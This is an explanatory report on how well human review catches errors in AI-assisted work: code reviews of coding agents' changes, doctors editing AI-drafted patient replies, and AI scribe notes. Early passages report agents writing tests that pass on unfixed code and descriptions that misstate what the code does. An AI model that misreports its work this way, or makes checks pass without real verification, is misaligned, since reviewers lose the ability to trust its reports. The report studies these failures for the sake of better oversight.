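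A failed test can be misleading because developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and those tests may reject a different solution that also works, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026). Developers don't always treat a failure as decisive. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), an agent's pull request had only about 15% lower odds of being merged for each additional automated check it failed.

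Tests give reviewers almost no help with maintainability. Tools that examine code without running it can find some maintainability problems, but they address only about 16% of the issues raised in manual review, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024). The same survey reports that reviewers seldom discuss security. If the tests don't cover security either, a weakness could pass both review and testing without anyone having looked for it.

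Mozilla's engineers monitor changes to make sure they don't break the automated tests, so most of the patches that later caused crashes in Firefox had presumably passed both the tests and review. An and colleagues recommend running tools that detect memory errors before review begins.

Speed is another property that both checks can miss. *Merged, Not Measured* examined coding agents' attempts to fix performance problems. Most of the merged fixes came with tests that also passed on the unfixed code. Such tests may show that the program still gives the right answers, but not that it has become faster. Reviewers can't measure speed by reading the changed lines, so a fix that had no effect could get through. The paper recommends that developers include a measurement that maintainers can repeat.

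A requirement that the author misunderstood or forgot is even harder to detect, because the tests and the description may contain the same mistake. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, but a condition in the code didn't implement it. All the AI reviewers approved the faulty condition. A human reviewer who trusted the description could do the same.

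The same coding agent may write the code, the tests and the description. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite evidence that agents' descriptions occasionally misstate what the code does. If an agent misreads a request to round prices down and rounds them up, it may also write a test that expects the higher price. The code will then pass its test and match its description, and the reviewer will have to check the original request to find the error.

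## Assigning reviewers one kind of error

A lone reviewer has to judge the behaviour, security, readability and tests of a change, and check all of it against the original request. A team can split this work by giving each reviewer one kind of error to look for. Each review is deliberately partial, and the team relies on the combined findings to cover the whole change. This helps only if reviewers find more of the errors assigned to them without missing many more of the other errors.

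### One class of fault for each reader

Researchers tested this idea in the 1990s on requirements specifications, which describe what a program has to do. (Here the specification was the document under review, not the reference.) Under the usual methods, every reader searched the whole specification for every kind of fault, either unaided or with a shared checklist. Scenario-based inspection works differently:

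1. The organisers sort possible faults into classes, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types.
2. For each class they write a scenario, a procedure that takes a reader through the document with questions aimed at that class.
3. Each reader follows one scenario alone and writes down every fault they notice.
4. The team combines the lists, usually at a meeting.

Porter, Votta and Basili compared the three methods in 1995 with 48 graduate students in teams of three. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels and one for a car's cruise control. The first had 42 known faults and the second had 26, none planted by the researchers. Readers had two hours alone with each specification. The table gives the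 average share of the known faults that teams found.

| | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Shared checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| One scenario each | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Across both documents, student teams using scenarios averaged 51% and professional teams 38%, compared with 35% and 21% for the other two methods combined. Each professional figure in the table is based on only two inspections, but scenarios did best in all four columns.

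According to *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000), the students who used scenarios in the 1995 experiment found significantly more of the faults their scenarios targeted than readers using other methods did, and found other faults about as often. This matters because Porter and Votta estimate that the three scenarios addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered. If the scenario readers had ignored everything outside their own scenarios, none of them would have found the other half.

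Readers had some help noticing those other faults, because they all received the full list of fault classes, read the whole document, and could report anything. A reviewer who sees only part of a draft, or whose form has room for only one kind of error, has fewer chances to notice the rest. A finding of "similar" rates also can't rule out a modest loss.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the advantage. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original materials with 30 participants at the University of Bari and found no benefit from scenarios. According to Regnell and colleagues' summary, the Bari readers weren't significantly better even at finding the faults their scenarios targeted. A study of 24 people in Linköping found no advantage either. In a study of 50 people at Strathclyde, scenarios beat checklists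 on the cruise control document but not on the water level document.

Regnell and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Hayes that suggests two reasons for the discrepancy. The American participants knew the specification's formal notation better, and cruise control was more common in American cars than European ones. The second reason doesn't fit the Strathclyde result well, because the Scottish readers benefited from scenarios only on the cruise control document. Another possible reason is that the people who devised the scenarios were involved in both successful experiments and may have taught the scenarios better or with more enthusiasm.

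### Reading as a tester, designer or user

Perspective-based reading divides the review by who will use the document instead of by class of fault. Basili, Green and colleagues tried a version at NASA, described in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, in which one reader designs tests from the specification, another drafts a high-level design and a third writes a user's manual. The tester checks whether each requirement gives enough information to write a test, whether another requirement would lead to a contradictory result, and whether a programmer could interpret the wording differently. For example, a requirement that an alarm should sound "when the water is high" fails the first of these checks because it doesn't specify the level.

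Twenty-five NASA developers took part over two runs. They reviewed specifications with their usual technique, learned the new one, and then reviewed different specifications with it. Basili and colleagues combined the individual results into simulated teams with one reader from each perspective, and these teams found more of the planted faults than teams using the usual technique. Individual readers did better with the new technique on specifications for a cash machine and a parking garage, but not significantly better on those for NASA's own flight software. Since everyone used the new technique last, some of the improvement could be due to practice.

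The method assumes that readers with different perspectives find different faults. Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students, ten for each perspective, on the cash machine and parking garage documents. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how many faults they found or in which ones. An earlier experiment in Kaiserslautern found that detection rates for five classes of fault didn't differ significantly between perspectives, although the method beat unaided reading. The benefit may therefore come from giving each reader something concrete to do, and three readers who all took the tester's perspective might have done as well.

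More detailed procedures don't seem to help much either. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile and Calefato (2004) gave 43 graduate students either a step-by-step scenario or a short checklist written from a particular perspective. The scenarios made no measurable difference to effectiveness or efficiency, and the students preferred the checklists. In a Norwegian experiment that Regnell and colleagues summarise, readers with extra instructions took longer and reported fewer potential faults.

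*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) pooled the available experiments on requirements documents. Teams using perspective-based reading did better than unaided teams but worse than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, so the case for dividing reviewers by perspective is weak. There is better evidence for dividing them by class of fault, but it comes from the method's inventors and has little independent support.

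### Reading the tests before the code

Reviewers can miss some kinds of fault even when nobody has told them to concentrate on others. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) planted bugs and maintainability problems in two changes to an open-source project. Each change included tests and production code (the program itself). Ninety-two developers reviewed one or both changes. Some saw the tests first, some saw the production code first, and others saw only the production code. The first two groups could switch between the tests and the production code. All the developers had instructions to look for both kinds of fault.

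| | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability problems found in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Starting with the tests raised the detection rate for bugs in tests by 23 percentage points and lowered the rate for maintainability problems in production code by 13 points. The other differences were not statistically significant. Reviewers may have had less attention left for the production code and used it to check whether the program worked. The size of the drop in maintainability detection is uncertain because the two code changes contained only five maintainability problems in total, and reviewers did much better on one change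 than on the other.

Reviewers who saw only the production code had less to review, but they found no more faults in it than reviewers who started with that code and also had tests to read. They finished about a minute sooner on average, though the differences in time weren't significant.

An overall measure can hide this kind of trade-off. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) summarizes the experiment as showing no significant effect on the overall quality and quantity of review comments. A team that tracked only those overall measures would not notice that its reviewers had begun to miss unclear code.

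Most reviewers read the production code before the tests. In Spadini and colleagues' survey of 103 developers, 18% always or almost always started with the tests. One respondent explained that reviewers get sloppier as they go on, and sloppiness does less harm in the tests. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked at GitHub reviews that covered both kinds of file and didn't follow alphabetical order. In 29% of them, the reviewer dealt with all the tests before any production code.

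### Failing to look and failing to recognise

A reviewer may miss a fault because they weren't looking for that type of fault, or because they saw it and didn't recognise it as a fault. If a share l of reviewers look for a type of fault, and a share k of those recognise it, then a share l × k notice it. Telling reviewers what to look for can raise l but not k, which depends on what they already know.

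In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review code for managing employees' holidays. The code did not check what users typed. In the version given to 80 participants, this allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. In the version given to the other 66, users could gain an advantage by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying which, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

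| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Found without a warning | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Most reviewers who found a flaw only after the warning said they had been looking for other things, such as incorrect behaviour or poor programming practice. A few had suspected the SQL injection earlier but weren't confident enough to report it. The warning helped far more with the SQL injection, a well-known attack, than with the negative number, even though the same kind of check would have prevented both.

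Some reviewers who still missed the flaw had the knowledge to recognise it. Among those who missed the negative-number flaw, ten blamed a lack of attention, nine had focused on other parts of the code, and only six mentioned a lack of knowledge or experience. Eight had found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted and mistook it for the security flaw. No group reviewed the code twice without a warning, so some of the 20 late discoveries may have come from the second look rather than the warning.

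*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people different instructions. Its 150 participants reviewed code that registers website users. The code contained two security flaws. When a database error occurred, it copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. Two more groups received the same security instruction plus a checklist, one with 22 general items and the other with seven items chosen to fit this code.

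| | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Told to look, general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Told to look, tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper's table gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) The paper reports that participants in the three security groups were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Their average detection rate was 54%, compared with 12%, so they were about four and a half times as likely to find one.

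If the instruction's only effect was to make everyone look, the second row estimates k, the share who can recognise each flaw. Dividing the first row by the second then gives l, the share who would have looked without being told. About a third of reviewers would have looked for weak password protection, but only about 7% for secrets in a log file. Both estimates are rough because some people who received the instruction still overlooked the relevant line.

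Participants' explanations support the distinction. Those given no special instructions most often said they missed the password in the log because they were focused on something other than security. Those told to look for security problems most often said they missed MD5 because they didn't know enough about it.

The checklists didn't significantly improve results, although even the general one had items pointing to both flaws. A checklist can remind a reviewer to ask whether an encryption method is strong, but the reviewer still has to know the answer. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. Of the 76 people with checklists, 32 found them helpful, so feeling helped was a poor guide to performance. However, the groups were small, and the estimates are compatible with the tailored checklist more than tripling the odds of finding either flaw, or more than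 halving them.

Neither experiment properly measured what reviewers missed by concentrating on security. The code in the 2022 experiment contained no other planted faults. In the 2021 experiment, 76 of the 146 participants found the ordinary bug in the first review, but none of the others reported it in the second. The warning may have narrowed their attention, but they also had little reason to report anything except a security flaw, and they might have missed the bug again anyway.

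### What a team of partial reviewers needs

Whether dividing the work pays off depends on how many faults reviewers still notice outside their own area. Suppose each of three general reviewers finds a share p of the faults of some type. If they miss faults independently of one another, the team finds 1 − (1 − p)³ of them. Now suppose one reviewer specialises in that type and finds a share a, while the other two specialise in something else and each find a share b. The team then finds

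1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)²

If nobody specialises in the type, the team finds only 1 − (1 − b)³. Here are the results for invented values, with p at 20% and a at 50%:

| | Faults with a specialist | Faults without one |
|---|---|---|
| Three general reviewers | – | 49% |
| Specialists who find 20% of other faults | 68% | 49% |
| Specialists who find 5% of other faults | 55% | 14% |

The students in the 1995 experiment were like the specialists in the middle row, who gained in their own area and lost nothing elsewhere. If specialists stop noticing faults outside their area, the team does only slightly better than three general reviewers on the types of fault it has a specialist for, and far worse on the rest. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same faults, so three general reviewers would find less than 49%. This strengthens the case for specialists, provided they cover every type of fault between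 them.

Teams can easily leave a type of fault unchecked accidentally. One participant in the 2022 experiment missed the weak password protection and explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." If everyone on a team assumes this and no such assessment exists, nobody checks for security faults.

At least one reviewer also needs the reference, and the order of the reviews matters. Suppose one person checks a translation against the original and another polishes the language without seeing the original. If the polishing comes last, it can introduce errors of meaning that nobody will check for. Nitzke's editor made such an error, turning a charge of crimes against humanity into an invitation to a meeting. Polishing first is safer, but it can remove awkward phrases that would have alerted the other reviewer, who must then be willing to question fluent sentences.

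Some faults fall between two reviewers' areas. A reviewer responsible for error handling might approve of the log file in the 2022 experiment, because recording the failed database command helps developers diagnose the failure. A reviewer responsible for password storage might check the encryption and never open the error-handling code. The flaw lies in the combination, so someone has to be responsible for how the parts interact. Two sections of a specification can also each make sense and still contradict each other.

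A team can also lose faults that its members have already found. In Porter and Votta's professional teams, meetings added 5.0% of the known faults but dropped 6.7% that individuals had already written down. For the students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers let others talk them out of a finding or could no longer reconstruct it. Specialists are especially exposed to this because colleagues without their knowledge may not see why something is a fault. A team can avoid this by starting from the combined written lists and removing an item only after someone shows it is a false alarm.

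## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients usually work alone, so no colleague will catch what they overlook. Patients send messages through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records. They wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). More than 100 health systems already use language models to draft replies, often through tools built into record software such as Epic. A clinician then edits and sends the draft.

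A doctor checking an AI-drafted reply can see the patient's message and record, but neither lists everything a good reply should contain. The doctor has to decide how urgent a symptom is and what else to ask, so a draft that leaves out a warning can look complete. When signing an AI-written visit note, a doctor can at least compare it with the conversation that took place.

### Four faulty drafts

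A 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* tested whether doctors notice such gaps. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area took part, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients and then "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

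| Error in the draft | Kind of error | What would normally expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in a medication's name | False statement | The patient's medication list, or knowledge of drug names |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement | Current guidelines |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | The symptoms, and knowledge of what they can mean |
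| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis taken for a stomach bug | Omission and false reassurance | The symptoms, and any record of diabetes |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so it can be mistaken for a stomach virus. The child had textbook signs of the condition, but the draft offered only generic advice about viruses.

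Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Fifteen missed the child's ketoacidosis. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, or about 53 of 80 chances to catch an error, so the other three errors were missed by about 13 physicians each.

For each of the four errors, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the draft unedited, and at least four more edited it without properly fixing the error. Only one physician dealt with all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty message.

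Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted them. At least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had therefore sent a message with an error in it. Their answers are understandable, since most of the drafts were fine and people can't take account of errors they haven't noticed. So a hospital can't use its doctors' satisfaction with a drafting tool as evidence that they are catching its mistakes.

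The results don't show whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements. The ketoacidosis error was missed most often, but only by about two more physicians, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 20. The 95% confidence interval for 13 misses out of 20 runs from about 41% to 85%. With only two errors of each kind, the particular cases would also matter as much as the kind. The misspelled medication complicates the idea that reviewers fix the errors they can see in a draft and miss the rest, because most physicians missed the typo even though a doctor who knows the drug could have spotted it from the draft alone.

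Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were good. To test this, they would have needed a second group that saw faulty drafts more or less often. They would also have needed a group that wrote replies without drafts, to show how many physicians would have recognised the ketoacidosis when no draft suggested a virus.

### How a draft changes what doctors write

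An earlier experiment in Boston, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), did compare edited drafts with replies that doctors wrote themselves. GPT-4 generated 100 cases of cancer patients with questions about symptoms, and an oncologist revised them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages in their usual way, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them acceptable to send.

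The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. Two physicians who hadn't written any of the replies sorted the content of all three kinds into ten categories, such as education, self-care advice and instructions to come in. The mix of content in the edited drafts differed significantly from that in the oncologists' own replies (p < 0.0001) but not from that in the unedited drafts (p = 0.81).

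The drafts included more education, self-care advice and instructions about what to do if things got worse. They less often included an instruction to come in, urgently or otherwise, or the doctor's next steps. GPT-4's drafts therefore seem to have influenced what the oncologists told patients, as well as how they worded it.

Editing the drafts also made the oncologists' replies more alike. Agreement on content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. This could benefit patients if the oncologists converged on good advice. But if a draft doesn't address an emergency, a second doctor who starts from the same draft may overlook it too.

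The oncologists judged that the drafts risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong or failed to convey it. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reported that 7% of the responses were unsafe if left unedited and 58% were acceptable without editing. But the 7.1% is a share of ratings rather than drafts. Two oncologists rated 56 of the drafts and one rated each of the others, so the 11 ratings could refer to anywhere from six to 11 drafts. The published results don't include how many of the dangerous drafts the oncologists corrected.

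Doctors in another experiment explained why they left some advice unchanged. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, different doctors wrote an answer from scratch, edited a draft from GPT-4o, and told the model what to change.

When they could edit the text directly, the ophthalmologists changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. They made 39 deletions but only 14 additions, and the edited drafts became about a quarter shorter. One draft advised patients to wait a week before washing their hair. An ophthalmologist who would have said two weeks left this in because it was "not completely wrong". The ophthalmologists seem to have edited when they objected to something in the draft, which is a poor way to find omissions.

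The doctors did catch some false statements. One draft assured patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye, and an ophthalmologist corrected it to say some steps do use needles. Another recommended six hours without food, when two are enough under the local anaesthetic surgeons typically use for cataracts.

The drafts also improved the answers. Other ophthalmologists, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited ones as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. Fourteen of the answers written from scratch received harmful ratings, compared with seven of those edited directly and five of those revised by giving the AI instructions. One doctor, asked whether a patient could take blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, wrote only that the patient should follow the doctor's instructions. Another said that when writing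 from scratch, "I always thought 'Am I forgetting something?'"

This is good evidence that a draft can remind doctors of things they would otherwise leave out. It applies best to standard questions, where the same answer suits most patients. The ophthalmologists had no individual patients or medical records to consider, so the experiment had no equivalent of the child with ketoacidosis. The edited answers were also nearly four times as long as those written without AI, which probably raised their completeness ratings.

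### Questions the drafts don't ask

Sometimes a doctor should answer a patient's message with a question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft said her medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

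The example comes from Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, who collected about 146,000 portal conversations from a large US hospital. They set aside most of these for training models and tested drafts on 700 messages in three sets:

- 300 real messages with the replies that clinicians had actually sent.
- 300 real messages with new replies by four nurses, who were asked what they would include if they had unlimited time.
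- 100 partly synthetic messages with new replies by clinicians, written under the same conditions as the nurses'.

The form for the new replies had a separate box for each kind of content, such as questions about symptoms or a plan in case the patient got worse. A language model then estimated how often replies and drafts included each kind. The drafts in this table came from three small models given no special guidance.

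| | Clinicians' replies, all three sets | Replies actually sent | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 38% | 89% |
| Treatment or testing plan | 19% | 27% | 82% |
| What to do if things get worse | 22% | 3% | 18% |

The drafts usually explained the problem and proposed a plan without asking for more information. This is a serious gap compared with replies by nurses who used a form that prompted them. But clinicians rarely asked such questions in the replies they sent, and they gave instructions on what to do if things got worse even less often than the drafts did. A busy doctor may be unlikely to add a missing question that their own reply might also have left out. The form's separate boxes probably helped the nurses ask for information, but the nurses also had more time and were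 different people from the clinicians who sent the replies.

The models also lacked context, because they received only a summary with the patient's age range, gender, medical problems, medications and up to ten recent encounters. Seegmiller and colleagues suspect that the replies clinicians sent drew on information scattered through the rest of the record.

To estimate how much editing a draft would need, Seegmiller and colleagues compared it with one clinician's reply to the same message. If m sentences match, the clinician would have to add a sentences and delete d, and the score is

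2m / (2m + a + d)

A score of 0 means the draft saves no editing, and 1 means it needs none. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described the kinds of content, averaged 0.26 on the partly synthetic messages, which the paper interprets as 26% less editing. About 20% of what it drafted matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician wrote. On the replies actually sent, the best of the methods tested on small models averaged only 0.15.

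These scores measure the distance between a draft and one clinician's reply, so they can't show how many errors reviewers would miss. If the draft correctly tells a patient when to go to the emergency department and the clinician's reply doesn't, the warning counts as text to delete. If both leave the warning out, the omission doesn't affect the score. Clinicians also differ a great deal from one another. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the average score was 0.24, about the same as Gemini's. Some clinicians object to backup plans because they think the burden on patients outweighs the benefit.

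No clinician edited the drafts for live use, because the hospital hadn't introduced AI drafting. The low scores are a reason to doubt that drafts save much work, but a doctor who receives a draft may accept wording and advice they would never have written.

### Drafts in everyday use

In practice, clinicians don't use most of the drafts they get. Physician's Weekly reports that in a pilot by Patricia Garcia and colleagues with 162 clinicians, the average clinician used 20% of the drafts. The time spent reading and writing replies didn't change, although the clinicians felt less burdened. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live trials, and nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. The high rates of drafts sent unedited in the simulations therefore probably don't reflect ordinary work. But a clinician who discards a draft may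 have read it first, and its advice could influence the reply.

Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent, while messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each. Neither figure shows how many clinical errors the physicians overlooked, because an overlooked error leaves no edit to count.

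The best field evidence on errors comes from Stanford. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from late 2024 and early 2025, giving it similar past messages and clinicians' replies for comparison. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts, about 8%.

The model found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians were filtering out many bad drafts when they decided which to use. They were especially likely to reject drafts that didn't fully answer the patient, used the wrong name or contained another patient's information.

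Some less obvious errors were relatively more common in the drafts clinicians used. These included failing to direct a patient to more urgent care (up 1.1 percentage points), following the wrong clinical guideline (0.9 points) and leaving out instructions on when to seek help (0.4 points). One would expect this pattern if clinicians reject drafts for obvious faults and overlook omissions. But the model found only 36 errors in all the used drafts, so each increase represents at most one or two messages.

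The model's error labels were also unreliable. On 100 messages that a physician checked, its labels exactly matched the physician's only half the time. The model found errors of clinical reasoning in 36 of the messages, while the physician found them in 54. Both assessed unedited drafts, so clinicians may have corrected some of the errors before sending the replies.

Clinicians may use drafts more often as the models improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 for a system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the drafts from those two systems to need less editing. Better drafts should contain fewer errors,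 but these ratings don't measure whether doctors would catch the ones that remain. If a clinician missed an omission, the draft would also seem to need less editing.

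## Doctors signing notes written by AI scribes

A doctor who signs a visit note was present for the events it describes, unlike a doctor answering a portal message. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note. The draft comes in sections, such as the history of the illness, the physical examination, and the assessment and plan. The doctor puts the useful sections into the patient's record, edits them and signs.

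Doctors usually check an AI scribe's draft against their memory of the visit instead of replaying the recording. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this makes omissions the hardest errors to find. A doctor may recognise a wrong dose on seeing it, but if the draft leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, the doctor has to recall it unprompted, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

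A doctor may also remember things that a recording missed. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible on the recording. The scribe wrote down an aspirin allergy, which could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. A doctor in the room would probably have heard the answer. Doctors also notice hesitation and body language, which an audio recording can't fully capture.

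According to Fox and colleagues, regulators in Great Britain don't count an AI scribe that summarises consultations as a medical device, because a clinician is meant to review each summary.

### Errors in the drafts

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians in California to assess an AI scribe's drafts of their notes during a two-month pilot. The physicians produced 7,545 notes with the scribe and assessed 356 of the drafts from memory, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit.

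Omissions were reported in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations, meaning information nobody had discussed, in 11.5%. Another 9.3% had unwanted inclusions, real details from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. In one case, the scribe listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

Omissions were the most common error, but physicians rated a larger share of hallucinations as a serious risk if uncorrected (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions). One serious omission was a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

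The paper describes 94.7% of the drafts as free from significant errors, meaning errors that risked serious harm, but only 68% raised no concerns. Physicians counted as an omission anything they would have included had they written the note. They couldn't report what they had forgotten, so the true rate of omissions by this standard may be higher than 18%.

Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes by having medical residents and researchers read aloud 11 scripts based on real visits, with the residents playing the doctor. The residents then checked the scribes' 44 drafts while the conversations were fresh in their memory. They found 127 errors, and 70% of the drafts had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

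In a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard primary care cases, according to HealthDay (2026). Both worked from audio recordings, and raters who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each note scored its quality. The Hospitalist reports that the largest gap was in a case of acute back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. In a heart failure case, the scores were 38.4 and 32.8, according to epocrates. The AI notes scored lower in all ten areas of quality, especially thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

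This was a demanding test for the scribes. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the doctor and patient wore masks. The human note-takers also had recordings, unlike doctors writing from memory. It is unclear whether the raters could hear the recordings. The raters' scores measured overall quality and don't show how many errors each draft contained. Ratings on the original version of this scale can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which the correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.07.

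### Checking drafts against a transcript

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 drafts. Some consultations were recordings with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others. An AI model compared each draft with the full transcript and flagged possible errors. Two models then tried to reject each of the more important ones, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this process in 177 drafts (31.3%).

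Two of the scribes recorded what patients said over the telephone as findings from a physical examination. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the draft listed the thumb splint as applied. Other drafts described an investigation as done when the clinician had only planned it.

A doctor who remembered the visit could recognise these errors, since most would know whether they had examined the patient. An invented date for when a symptom started is harder to check from memory. For example, when a patient said the pain started "yesterday", one scribe supplied a calendar date. Without a patient record, the scribes also invented names and sexes. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of drafts with an error to 24.8%.

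The share of drafts with a confirmed error depends heavily on how strict the checkers are. Fox and colleagues had one model judge 1,295 of the possible errors under two sets of instructions. The model confirmed 9% when told to reject anything it defensibly could, and 79% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of drafts with a confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%.

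Clinicians' judgements suggest that 31.3% is a low estimate. One physician upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and another upheld all 12 in a separate sample. They also judged that all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were real. However, as the paper acknowledges, they may simply have tended to agree with any error they were shown.

| Study | What judges examined | What they checked it against | Omissions |
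|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits | Their own memory of the visit | In 18% of drafts |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 drafts from scripted visits | A script they had just read aloud | 69% of errors |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 drafts from recorded or written consultations | The full transcript | In 15% of drafts; 23% of errors |

In the last column, judges with a transcript didn't consistently find more omissions than doctors relying on memory, though one might expect them to. The strict standard explains part of this. The AI panel confirmed only 6% of the possible omissions that a dedicated search proposed, compared with 25% of the possible fabrications. It often rated a missing fact as not important enough, and in a quarter of the rejected omissions that Fox and colleagues rechecked, the fact appeared elsewhere in the draft. The products and visits also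 differed between studies, so the table can't show how much the doctors in California forgot.

A transcript also contains more than a good note should. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, scribes most often omitted social circumstances, normal findings and patient-reported symptoms. A doctor might leave out some of these on purpose.

Notes written by clinicians also have gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox et al., 2026), a companion paper, used AI models to compare 98 such notes from two research collections with their transcripts. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy in the first collection. The audit of the scribes had no human notes for comparison, so it can't show whether the scribes did better or worse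 than doctors would have.

### What doctors change before signing

All of these studies examined drafts, so they show what doctors need to correct but not what they miss. In the California pilot, doctors left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited, but they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so all 143 could have been good drafts. Some doctors changed about 2% of the words on average and one changed 69%, but a doctor who rewrites a note in their own style may still overlook a wrong dose.

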